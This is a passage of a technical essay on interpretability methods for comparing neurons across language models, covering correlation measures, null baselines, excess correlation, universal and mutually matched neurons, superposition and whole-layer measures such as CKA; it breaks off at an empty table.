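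This could also mislead a same-index comparison. Suppose fine-tuning only lowered an on/off neuron's bias, so that it fired on 0.25% of tokens instead of 1%, all of them tokens on which it had fired before. The correlation between its old and new activations would be 0.50. The neuron would look heavily altered, although it would still respond to the same direction in its input vectors and would only have become more selective.

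### Before or after the activation function

An activation function changes correlations because it changes the shape of the distributions. For two standard normal pre-activations with correlation ρ, the correlation after ReLU is

r = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1] / (π − 1)

ReLU reduces a correlation of 0.9 only to 0.87, but it changes −0.9 to −0.45. When two neurons have a strong negative correlation, one is nearly always negative when the other is positive, and ReLU turns every negative value into 0. Even a correlation of −1 becomes only −0.47. The effect is much larger if the neurons are rarely active, as in the last column of the table, which assumes pre-activations with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.

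| Correlation before ReLU | After ReLU, neurons active on half of tokens | After ReLU, neurons active on 2.3% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| −0.9 | −0.45 | −0.01 |

The activation function can also raise the correlation. Suppose the pre-activations of two neurons vary independently with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 10 on the same 1% of tokens and −3 on the rest. Before the activation function, r is 0.63 because the unrelated variation below zero lowers it. ReLU or GELU removes almost all of that variation, and r rises to 0.99.

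For most purposes, it is better to correlate activations than pre-activations, and Verma and Elbayad also use activations when they match the neurons of two models. Variation in the pre-activation far below zero makes no difference to what a network computes, so agreement or disagreement there is weak evidence about whether two neurons do the same job. In a same-index comparison, the pre-activation correlation is a useful supplement to the activation correlation because it can show whether a neuron's response to the input has changed even where the neuron now rarely fires. A threshold chosen for one correlation should not be applied to the other.

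### Alternatives to the Pearson correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each activation with its rank among that neuron's activations and computes r on the ranks. It detects any relationship in which one neuron rises whenever the other does, even a curved one, and an extreme value affects the result only through its rank. Statisticians often recommend it for heavy-tailed data. In simulations in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025), tests of independence based on Pearson's r had badly distorted error rates for heavy-tailed variables, while the error rates of rank-based tests stayed close to the intended rate.

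Rank correlation suits sparse neurons poorly because ranks do not show how much stronger one activation is than the next. In the example with r = 0.99, the 1% of tokens on which both neurons are strongly active occupy only the top 1% of the ranks. With GELU, the other 99% have small, unrelated activations that each get their own rank, and the Spearman correlation is 0.03. With ReLU, nearly all of those tokens tie at zero, and the correlation is about 0.88. For neurons that are purely on or off, Spearman and Pearson are identical, so ranking does not raise the maximum correlation they can reach. Ranking also takes more computation than Pearson, which needs only running totals, because a token's rank depends on all the other tokens.

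Mutual information covers relationships of any form, so it would detect the gated pair whose products cancel. When Li and colleagues matched image classifiers using both mutual information and correlation, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer were the same. Their plots of activations for several pairs of units also showed simple joint distributions, which fits this result. This is good evidence that r was adequate in the early layers of those networks, but weaker evidence about language model neurons that fire on one token in 10,000.

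Their estimate of mutual information loses detail for such neurons. They took 60,000 random activations and sorted each unit's values into bins that each held 5% of them, plus a special bin for values at or near zero. If a neuron fires on 1% of samples, all 600 firings fall into one bin, so the estimate can show that two neurons fire together, but not whether they agree on which firings are strong. A neuron that fires on one sample in 10,000 would fire only about six times. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships, and its maximum depends on the firing rate. Two identical on/off neurons share 0.69 nats (the natural unit of information) if they fire on half of all tokens, and 0.001 if they fire on one in 10,000. Ranking neurons by their best mutual information would therefore put perfect matches between rarely firing neurons near the bottom.

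Robust correlations, such as the biweight correlation used by Hardin and colleagues, give less weight to points far from the bulk of the data. *Robust Correlation Analyses* reports that two other robust methods lose some statistical power on normal data, up to 6% for one and 23% for the other, but resist outliers that distorted both Pearson and Spearman correlations. For a neuron that is active on 1% of tokens, however, the firings are the outliers. Hardin and colleagues set their method to withstand corruption in up to 20% of the data, so it could discard every firing and compute the correlation only from tokens on which both neurons are silent.

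They note that an outlying value can be meaningful, and they suggest using the two coefficients together. They treat a gene pair as suspect if either coefficient exceeds 0.85 in absolute value and the two differ by more than 1. For neurons that are active on most tokens, a smaller difference threshold could help flag correlations that depend on a few extreme activations, such as those on BOS tokens. For sparse neurons, it would flag nearly every good match.

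The last option treats one neuron as a yes/no label and asks how well the other predicts it. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the second neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the first fires than on a random token where it doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect separation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use AUC within a single model to compare neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to imitate an MLP layer. They selected pairs whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction, which gave evidence of a match independent of the activations. The median AUC was at least 0.977.

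Unlike correlation, the AUC can reach 1 even when a feature and a neuron fire at different rates. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the median feature fired about a third as often as its matching neuron. With activations reduced to on or off, such a pair could not correlate above about 0.58.

A high AUC is too easy to get when firings are rare. Shabalin and Piotrowski show one pair with an AUC of 0.9997 and a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of a million tokens, and a candidate match ranks 300 other tokens above those 100 and the rest below them. The AUC is still 0.9997, although the neuron fires on none of the candidate's 300 strongest tokens. The AUC also ignores how strongly the labelled neuron fires, depends on where the researcher sets the threshold for firing, and changes when the two neurons swap roles.

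Computing r for billions of pairs takes less computation than any of these coefficients, so it makes sense to search with r on the activations and examine only the best candidates more closely. For each candidate, a researcher could report the number of firings and shared firings, the ceiling from the sorted lists, and the AUC in both directions. Readers could then tell a best match of 0.31 that reaches its ceiling and has thousands of shared firings from a best match of 0.31 that rests on one token.

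## What counts as a high correlation: baselines and thresholds

With 100 million tokens, sampling noise alone gives most neurons a best match of about 0.0004, so nearly every correlation in a large study is statistically significant. Significance tells a researcher little, because two language models run on the same text will always have some neurons whose activations are somewhat correlated. A null baseline, which measures how high r gets when the same search is run with the relationship of interest removed, is a more useful comparison. Researchers have built such baselines by shuffling one model's tokens, using untrained networks, and randomly mixing the neurons of a layer. Whether a correlation looks high can depend on which baseline is used.

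### Shuffled tokens

Shuffling tests whether a match depends on both models responding to the same input. Dravid and colleagues recorded activations as usual, then shuffled the flattened token positions of one model before computing correlations. Each neuron kept the same values, and so the same firing rate and skew, but those values no longer lined up with the same tokens in the other model. Across three shuffles for each pair of models, only about 20 to 100 mutual best matches remained. That number did not grow systematically with model size, whereas on aligned text it did. The shape of the activations and the size of the search therefore can't explain the matches they found.

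However, shuffling single tokens is a lenient test. It breaks up runs of similar activations within a sequence, a problem Yuan and Shou warn of, and so makes the null distribution too narrow. For neurons that keep one value throughout each 512-token document, it would lower the highest correlation expected by chance in a million tokens from about 0.10 to 0.0044, so a spurious correlation of 0.10 would look highly significant.

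Shuffling whole sequences avoids this. It pairs one model's activations on sequence 7, for example, position by position with the other model's activations on an unrelated sequence, such as 412. This preserves the dependence within each sequence and any effect of position. A researcher can also restrict the shuffle to sequences of the same type, pairing code only with code. The table shows the results of the three shuffles for two pairs of neurons from earlier examples. The neurons in each pair are independent apart from the shared property named in the first column.

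| Shared property | Actual r | Tokens shuffled | Sequences shuffled | Sequences shuffled within code and within prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More active in code (20% of documents) | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Jump of 30 on the first of 512 tokens | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Both matches look real when compared with a baseline that shuffles tokens. Shuffling within document types shows that the first match comes entirely from the preference for code, and shuffling sequences shows that the second comes entirely from position.

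These values are inferences from the formulas, since Dravid and colleagues shuffled only single tokens. Their narrower null probably made little difference to their stronger matches. With their 10 million tokens, even neurons that never change within a 512-token sequence would have a best chance correlation of only about 0.03 among 524,288 candidates. Position effects are the better reason to shuffle sequences, because they don't shrink with more data. Shuffling sequences requires one more table of products. A program that keeps running totals can pair each sequence in a batch with the next one, provided that they come from different documents and have the same length.

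### Untrained networks

Two networks could also have correlated neurons just because they have similar architectures and read the same words. To test this, Dravid and colleagues ran their matching procedure on networks with random initial weights, using three random seeds. They found very few matches, again with no consistent trend as the networks grew, even though larger networks offer more candidates.

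Untrained networks are a harder test than shuffled tokens because both networks still respond to the same text. Suppose each neuron in two untrained networks responds only to the current token, with a random value for each token, and the text consists of 100 equally common tokens. Each neuron then has only 100 activation values, which repeat throughout the text, so the correlation between two unrelated neurons has a standard error of about 0.1 however long the text is. The best of 98,304 candidates would reach a correlation of about 0.4.

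Real text has far more distinct tokens, and attention adds variation from the context. But a few very common tokens make up a large share of any sample, so the best match between untrained networks could still be well above the sampling noise. Dravid and colleagues report the number of matches in untrained networks, not the size of the correlations. A study that attributes a best match of 0.3 to training should report both the sampling noise and the best match between untrained networks.

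### Random mixing and excess correlation

A match that passes both of those tests may still not show anything special about the individual neuron. Two networks could hold the same information in a layer but divide it among their neurons differently, and then some combination of neurons in one would resemble a given neuron in the other about as well as any single neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues designed their baseline to test this. They multiplied the activations of a layer of 4,096 neurons by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random normal numbers, which gives 4,096 new "neurons", each a random weighted sum of all the real ones. The mixing can generally be undone, so it loses no information, but the new "neurons" no longer correspond to individual real ones.

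Excess correlation is the difference between a neuron's best match among real neurons and its best match among the mixed ones, averaged over the comparison models:

excess(i) = (1/M) Σₘ [ max r(i, real neurons of model m) − max r(i, mixed neurons of model m) ]

M, the number of comparison models, was four. If a neuron's best matches have correlations of 0.82, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.85, and its best mixed matches have correlations of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, the averages are 0.80 and 0.20, so the excess correlation is 0.60.

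The same excess can describe different neurons. A best match of 0.55 with a baseline of 0.05 gives an excess of 0.5, and so does a best match of 0.95 with a baseline of 0.45, though the second neuron has a far better counterpart. A neuron whose baseline is above 0.5 can't reach an excess of 0.5. It therefore helps to report the best match and the baseline alongside the excess.

The baseline depends on the layer. Suppose a neuron has an exact copy in the other network, in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. A random mixture gives the copy only a small share of the total weight, so the best of 4,096 mixtures would correlate with the neuron at about 0.06, for an excess of 0.94. If the copy instead had 100 times the variance of each other neuron, it would still account for only 2.4% of the layer's total variance. But mixing uses the raw activations, so the copy would have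 ten times as much influence on every mixture. The best mixture would then reach about 0.49, and the excess correlation would fall to 0.51.

Subtracting a baseline made from sums of thousands of activations probably favours sparse neurons. Such a sum tends towards a normal distribution unless a few neurons dominate it, and a rarely active neuron can't correlate strongly with a normally distributed one. Pairing the two neurons' activations in sorted order gives the highest possible correlation. For an on/off neuron, this is 0.27 if it fires on 1% of tokens, 0.11 at 0.1% and 0.04 at one token in 10,000. With a best match of 0.55, the rarest of these neurons would therefore pass a threshold of 0.5 above the baseline, but a neuron with normally distributed activations and a baseline of 0.3 would fail.

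This is an inference from the definition. The low baseline is not exactly an error, because the baseline was meant to test whether an individual neuron is special, and a sparse neuron is special if no random mixture can resemble it. But a low baseline makes the threshold easier for sparse neurons to pass than for others. This could explain some of the high skew and kurtosis that Gurnee and colleagues found among universal neurons, and plotting the raw best-match correlations against kurtosis would show how much.

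### What Gurnee and colleagues found

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) were above this threshold, although the paper gives 1.23% elsewhere. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

A neuron in GPT-2 medium with a good counterpart in one copy of the model usually had one in the others. For each neuron, the researchers compared the highest and lowest of its four best-match correlations, one per copy. The gap averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for the universal ones.

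They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but their results give mixed support. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 36,864 MLP neurons, but about 1,530 are universal in GPT-2 small and about 460 in Pythia-160M. Pythia-160M was trained on different text, without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and with a different way of encoding position. Any of these differences might matter more than size, but we can't tell from one model of each kind.

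Most of the universal neurons had a recognisable role. The researchers labelled every token with several hundred properties, such as whether it contains a digit or is a plural noun, and measured how much of each neuron's variance each label explained. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which activates on a particular word or part of a word and is usually in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons responded to the previous token, to grammatical forms, or to topics such as places in Canada.

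In the later layers, almost all of the universal neurons raised or lowered the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years. This suggests that the procedure picks out neurons worth studying. But the families only include neurons above the threshold, so they don't show how many of the 97,000 below it would look just as interpretable.

### How much the threshold matters

Gurnee and colleagues say that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* shows how much the result depends on the choice of threshold. The researchers compared five copies of GPT-2 small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, or 25%, 50% and 75% of training. They took one copy as the reference and calculated its neurons' excess correlation with each of the other four copies separately. The table gives the share of neurons whose excess correlation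 exceeded each threshold, averaged over the models.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Raising the threshold by 0.1 cuts the share of universal neurons by half or more each time, so at 300,000 training steps a researcher could report anything from 2% to 11% of neurons as universal. There is no sign of a gap between universal and ordinary neurons that would provide a natural cutoff. The choice of threshold has much less effect on the trend over training, since the share grew by about a fifth between the first and last checkpoints at every threshold. A fixed threshold therefore seems adequate for comparing models or checkpoints, but a statement such as "5% of neurons are universal" means little unless the threshold is given.

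These figures come from the first version of the paper (July 2025). A later version uses a different definition and different checkpoints, so its percentages are not directly comparable.

The 5.71% at 300,000 steps is also higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The smaller sample, 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, probably doesn't explain the difference, because chance correlations at 5 million tokens are tiny except for neurons that fire only a handful of times. The definition has some effect, because averaging over four models smooths out an unusually good match with one of them, so counting each pair separately gives a larger share. If best matches vary between copies of GPT-2 small as they do for the universal neurons of GPT-2 medium, this increase is only about 5% by a rough calculation.

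The studies differ in other ways too. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* used a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, stopped at 75% of training, and does not mention dropping BOS and newline tokens. If it kept BOS tokens, neurons whose activations jump on them would correlate strongly with each other, but the random mixtures would contain the same jumps, which would raise the baseline. The published figures don't show which of these differences matters most.

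### Persistence and the effect of zeroing neurons

Of the neurons that were universal (correlation above 0.5) at one training checkpoint, more than 80% were still universal at a later one. This share was over 90% in the last two of the 12 layers and lowest in the middle layers. If passing the threshold at one checkpoint were independent of passing it at the next, only about 5.6% would have remained universal by 200,000 steps.

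The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56%, and at least 80% of the early ones stayed universal, so between 15% and 32% of those at 200,000 steps must have been new. Some of this turnover comes from the cutoff, because a neuron whose excess correlation slips from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost. Correlating the neurons' excess correlations at the two checkpoints would measure stability without a cutoff.

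To test whether universal neurons matter to the model, the researchers set these neurons' outputs to zero and measured the change in next-token predictions. They used the loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Zeroing all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, and zeroing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect of any layer. According to the paper, zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little.

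The last result is hard to accept as stated, because it would mean that GPT-2 small makes nearly the same predictions with about 94% of its MLP neurons switched off. The paper does not report the size of this control group, and the result would be easier to believe if the group were much smaller.

The comparison also needs a better-matched control. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large weights, and removing neurons with large weights is likely to disturb a model more than removing the same number of others. The first-layer effect might come from the unigram neurons there, since zeroing them all at once would remove much of what the model adds to its representation of each word. Comparing universal neurons with others from the same layer that have similar weights and firing rates would show whether universality itself predicts importance.

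### Mutual best matches instead of a threshold

Dravid and colleagues match two neurons from different networks when each is the other's most correlated neuron, and they call these Rosetta neurons. This rule needs no correlation cutoff. A pair with r = 0.1 counts if neither neuron has a better partner, while a pair with r = 0.9 doesn't count if either neuron correlates at 0.91 with another neuron in the other network.

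The mutual rule counts duplicates very differently from an excess correlation threshold. Suppose one network has five nearly identical neurons for the word "on" and another has three. All five can have a high excess correlation, and would then count as universal. Under the mutual rule, between one and three pairs match, and small differences decide which. Near-duplicates like the BOS neurons are common among Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons, so the two methods could give quite different counts for the same pair of models. The mutual count is closer to the number of features that have a neuron in both networks, while the threshold count is closer to the number of neurons that have a counterpart.

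Dravid and colleagues applied the rule to pairs of similar-sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons each. They also matched image generators with image recognition models of 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. In both cases the number of matches followed a power law,

matches = c × N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant for each pair of families, and the exponent α lay between about 0.5 and 0.7. The fits were very close, with R² around 0.99. An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matched neurons but a smaller share of them. From 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a 50-fold increase, the number of matches would grow 7-fold to 15-fold and the share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its initial value.

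The trend also held when the researchers kept only neurons that matched in three families, and when they accepted pairs within each other's top k matches instead of requiring each neuron to be the other's best match. DINOv3, a family of image models, did not follow the trend. Its training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect this constraint changes how features are distributed over neurons.

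Gurnee and colleagues' counts don't fit the power law either. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 predicts 1.6 to 2 times as many matches. They found about 18% fewer universal neurons in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the law, because it comes from only two models and uses a different definition of a match, but it shows that the share of shared neurons can fall with size at quite different rates.

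### A possible meaning for 0.5

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues propose a model that also helps to interpret r. In it, a neuron's activation is the sum of one main feature, traces of many other features, and noise. Its isolation score s is the variance that comes from the main feature divided by the variance from everything else. If neurons in two networks share a main feature and everything else in them is unrelated, their correlation is

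r = 1 / √( (1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′) )

where s and s′ are their isolation scores. When the two scores are equal this simplifies to s/(1 + s), which is the share of each neuron's variance that comes from the shared feature. An isolation score of 1 gives r = 0.5, a score of 4 gives 0.8 and a score of 9 gives 0.9.

On this view, the shared feature accounts for half of each neuron's activity when r = 0.5. This gives the customary threshold some justification, though the paper doesn't make the connection. The justification applies to r itself, not to excess correlation, which reaches 0.5 only when r exceeds 0.5 by the amount of the baseline.

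The power law follows from how a network might divide its neurons among features:

1. Features differ in importance, and the importance of the feature in k-th place is proportional to k^(−β), with β above 1.
2. A network with N neurons has a total amount of isolation to distribute that is proportional to N.
3. Making a feature cleaner helps less and less, so the benefit of an isolation score s is the feature's importance times log(1 + s).
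4. The best allocation gives the most important features the highest scores and gives nothing to features beyond a certain rank. That rank grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

The number of features above any fixed isolation score also grows as N^(1/β), so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from about 2 down to 1.4. Changing the cutoff changes the constant c but not the exponent, which is consistent with the results Dravid and colleagues got when they varied k.

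The model seems to explain the growth in matches better than the distribution of correlations within one network. It implies that the number of features with a correlation above r is proportional to (1 − r)^(1/β). With an exponent of 0.6, raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 would remove about a third of the matches. In GPT-2 small, raising the cutoff for excess correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 removed almost four fifths of the universal neurons at 300,000 steps. These two ranges are roughly equivalent, assuming a baseline of about 0.2. Real neurons for the same feature may also differ in firing rate, which lowers r even when both are well isolated, but the gap seems wide enough to support the conclusion despite these caveats.

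### Checking the matches against other evidence

A baseline can show that a match is unlikely to be an artefact, but not that matched neurons differ from the others in any way that matters. Dravid and colleagues tested for such a difference with measures that do not use the correlations. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the kurtosis of the similarities, which is high if the neuron mainly affects a few tokens. The average kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near that of a normal distribution for the rest.

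For image models, GPT-5.4 was given the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, the share of neurons judged to have such a feature rose among matched neurons and fell among the others. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

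Dravid and colleagues chose one matched and one unmatched neuron from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, both of which seemed to respond to JavaScript in the Pile, and used each to pick out the JavaScript functions in the six-language code collection. They scored the selections with F1, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. The matched neuron scored 0.98, the unmatched one 0.09 and a random selection 0.06. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the matched neuron's selection improved its predictions of new JavaScript almost exactly as much as fine-tuning it on the true JavaScript functions.

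The difference is striking, but it comes from comparing only one neuron of each kind. The researchers chose the matched neuron because it had the strongest average response among all matched neurons labelled as JavaScript-related, so a typical matched neuron might do worse. Repeating the test on many topics, with several neurons per topic, would show how reliably a mutual match predicts selectivity.

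## When correlation misleads about shared representation

A baseline can show that two neurons correlate more than chance, position or the type of text would explain. It takes a further step to conclude that their networks share a representation, meaning that both hold the same information in a form that later layers can use. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several ways in which two networks can be alike. They may give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information in a layer, or have individual components that do the same specialised job. Correlating neurons tests most directly for matching components. The argument from there to a shared representation runs roughly as follows:

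1. Two neurons correlate strongly on a sample of text.
2. They also agree on kinds of text that are rare in the sample.
3. They agree because both respond to the same feature, and not because each responds to something that usually accompanies it.
4. Therefore both networks represent that feature.

A claim that the networks also use the feature in the same way needs evidence about what the neurons do to later layers.

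Conversely, the other network may still represent what neuron k represents even if none of its neurons correlates with k. Concluding otherwise assumes that a network always represents a feature in a single neuron, and counterexamples are easy to construct.

### Low correlation despite shared content

Suppose network A has two independent neurons, x and y, each with variance 1, and network B has two neurons with activations (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which are A's axes rotated by 45 degrees. The correlation of x with each of B's neurons is only 1/√2, or about 0.71. But B still encodes the same information, because adding its two activations and dividing by √2 gives x exactly, and subtracting them instead gives y.

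With more neurons, a rotation can make the correlations almost vanish. Suppose network A has 3,072 independent neurons with equal variance, the number in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, and B's neurons are a random rotation of A's. The correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is then one entry of the rotation matrix. The squares of the 3,072 entries in a row add up to 1, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.018, and the largest in the row is about 3.6 times that, or 0.065. These are the true correlations, so using more tokens would not raise them. Judged by their best-matching neurons, the networks would seem to have almost nothing in common, although reversing the rotation recovers every activation in A.

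The baseline in Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation uses nearly the same calculation, mixing a layer's neurons at random. A network that held the same information in randomly rotated form would therefore have an excess correlation of about 0 for every neuron. This is intended, so a low excess correlation is not evidence that two networks hold different information.

The hidden layers of two MLPs are unlikely to be exact rotations of each other. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, so in general no choice of incoming weights would make one network's neurons equal to a rotated version of the other's. Smaller groups of neurons could still mix their features differently in the two networks.

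A network can also divide a feature among several neurons. Suppose a neuron in A fires on the 1% of tokens that name a city, while B has four neurons, for cities in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas, and each fires on a quarter of those tokens. A's neuron correlates at only about 0.5 with each of them, the highest value their unequal firing rates allow, but it would correlate perfectly with their sum. When one network splits a rare feature evenly over n neurons, each correlates at about 1/√n with a single neuron for that feature in the other network.

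Mixing features has a similar effect. If one neuron carries the sum of features 1 and 2 and another carries the sum of 1 and 3, and the features are independent with equal variance, the neurons' covariance is half of each neuron's variance, so r = 0.5. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* gives the correlation between a neuron that carries a single feature and one that mixes that feature equally with n − 1 others as 1/√n, which is 0.58 for n = 3.

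In the case of features 1 + 2 and 1 + 3, it isn't clear that the networks share all their content, because neither neuron alone shows which of its two features is active. A better example is a network in superposition, which represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Here are two networks that each represent the same six features with four neurons:

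| Neuron | Features in network A | Features in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

Each feature activates its own pair of neurons in each network. Feature 1, for example, activates neurons 1 and 2 in A, and neurons 1 and 3 in B. If the features are rare enough that two are hardly ever active together, a later layer in either network can compute which one is active. But no neuron in A shares more than two of its three features with any neuron in B, so every neuron's best-match correlation is 2/3.

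Small trained networks arrange the same features differently. *Superposition disentanglement* trained pairs of networks from different random initializations to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and reconstruct them. It then compared neurons between the two networks by their weights on the features both networks represented. Almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5.

### What Li and colleagues found in image classifiers

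In an early large test, Li and colleagues checked whether the missing matches were hidden in groups of units. They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, from different random starts. The copies performed almost equally well, classifying between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly.

The researchers first matched single units, with and without the rule that each unit can be used only once. They then trained a linear model, a LASSO, to predict each unit in one network from all the units in the same layer of another. A LASSO minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so each prediction uses only a few units. The table gives the results for the five convolutional layers.

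| Layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

With the strongest penalty, the error was close to 0.5 in every layer, presumably the error of a model that explains none of the variance. If so, the units of one network explained about two thirds of the variance of another's units in the first layer and about a quarter in the second.

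In these two layers, the penalty hardly raised the error, so a few units did nearly as well as all of them. With a slightly larger penalty, the first-layer model used an average of 4.7 units for each prediction and had an error of 0.235. The second-layer model used 2.5 units with a penalty of 0.001. Li and colleagues concluded that some features in these layers have their own unit, which reappears in other networks, while others are spread over a few units.

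Li and colleagues also grouped units from both networks by their prediction weights. Most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each network, but some larger groups had four from each, and the two sets of four seemed to span the same four-dimensional space. Grouping the units by their correlations gave similar results. In the second layer, four units in one network and three in another responded to green objects. They describe the networks as learning the same low-dimensional subspaces with different basis vectors. This is much closer to the 45-degree rotation and the four city neurons than to a random rotation of a whole layer.

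The evidence for this is good only in the first two layers. In the other three, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The networks may differ there, or the fitting may have failed. In the fifth layer, adding a penalty lowered the error from 0.484 to 0.436. The unpenalised model could have used the same weights, so its fitting had not found the best prediction.

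### High correlation without shared content

Two neurons can have a high r and still disagree completely on rare tokens. Suppose a neuron in network A and one in network B both have an activation of 1 on personal names, which make up 5% of the tokens. The neuron in A also fires on insults and the one in B on chemical formulas, each of which makes up 0.05% of the tokens. Their correlation is 0.99 over all tokens, but −1 over the insults and formulas alone.

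More tokens of the same text wouldn't change either number. Each token's influence on r depends on how far the activations are from their means, so rare tokens have a large effect only if the neurons respond to them strongly. If the activations on insults and formulas were 10 instead of 1, r would fall to 0.48. A researcher who cares about a rare kind of text, such as requests for dangerous information, should also compute r on a sample of that text. This also applies to same-index comparison, because fine-tuning could change a neuron's response to a few unusual prompts and leave r close to 1.

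Two neurons can also be correlated because they follow the same surface property of the input. Suppose a neuron in A responds to "bank" only when it means a financial institution, and a neuron in B responds to "bank" in any sense. If 95% of the uses in the sample are financial, r is about 0.97, even though the first neuron shows that A distinguishes two senses of the word and the second shows only that B recognises the word. In a sample with as many riverbanks as financial banks, r would be 0.71. Text chosen to separate a shared meaning from a shared word is therefore more informative than a larger sample of ordinary text. Shuffling sequences wouldn't expose the problem, because the correlation does depend on the words.

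Finally, neurons that respond to the same inputs may have different effects, because those effects depend on the output weights, which are not used to compute r. For example, some of the late-layer neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied raise the probability of a set of next tokens, and others lower it. Two neurons in different networks could therefore have r = 1 even if one promotes a set of tokens and the other suppresses it.

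Units that detect the same feature can also differ in how strongly they respond. Li and colleagues found second-layer units that detect horizontal lines in three of their networks, with average activations of 121.8, 27.2 and 26.9. It is unknown whether later layers made up for the difference.

Comparing output weights directly doesn't work for independently trained networks, because each has its own coordinates for the vectors that pass between layers. Two other comparisons would work:

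- Multiply each neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the networks have the same vocabulary, this gives two lists of effects on the same tokens, which a researcher can correlate. It is most useful for late layers, where neurons affect the predictions fairly directly.
- Set the matched neurons to zero, or to a high value, in both networks and compare how the predictions change on the same text.

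Zeroing the universal neurons of GPT-2 showed that they affect its predictions, but not that matched neurons have the same effects.

Evidence from single models suggests that similar activations or outputs needn't mean similar computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse imitations of those layers, and measured how the output of each responds to small changes in the input, using the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian). In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the layer's. The features that matched a single neuron reached that value on their own, and the rest reached about 0.05. So most of the transcoder's features helped reproduce the layer's output without responding to the input as the layer does.

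### What whole-layer measures add

Researchers often compare whole layers instead of single neurons, which avoids the assumption that a feature sits in one neuron. Three common measures answer different questions:

- Linear regression predicts each neuron in B from all the neurons in A, and reports the share of variance explained (R²). It measures how much of B's layer a later layer could read out of A's with a weighted sum. The result can differ in the two directions.
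- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most, then repeats this for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It measures how many directions the layers share, however little variance those directions have.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the inputs that are similar to each other in A's layer are also similar in B's.

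Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the usual formula for CKA:

CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr((XXᵀ)²) × tr((YYᵀ)²) )

X and Y are the two networks' activation tables, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's mean. tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of neurons, one from each network. A best-match search already computes those covariances, so CKA needs little more than the covariances within each network. CKA stays the same if either layer's activations are rotated or all multiplied by the same nonzero number.

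The toy cases show the difference. The last row assumes independent features with equal variance.

| Case | Best-match r | Regression R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
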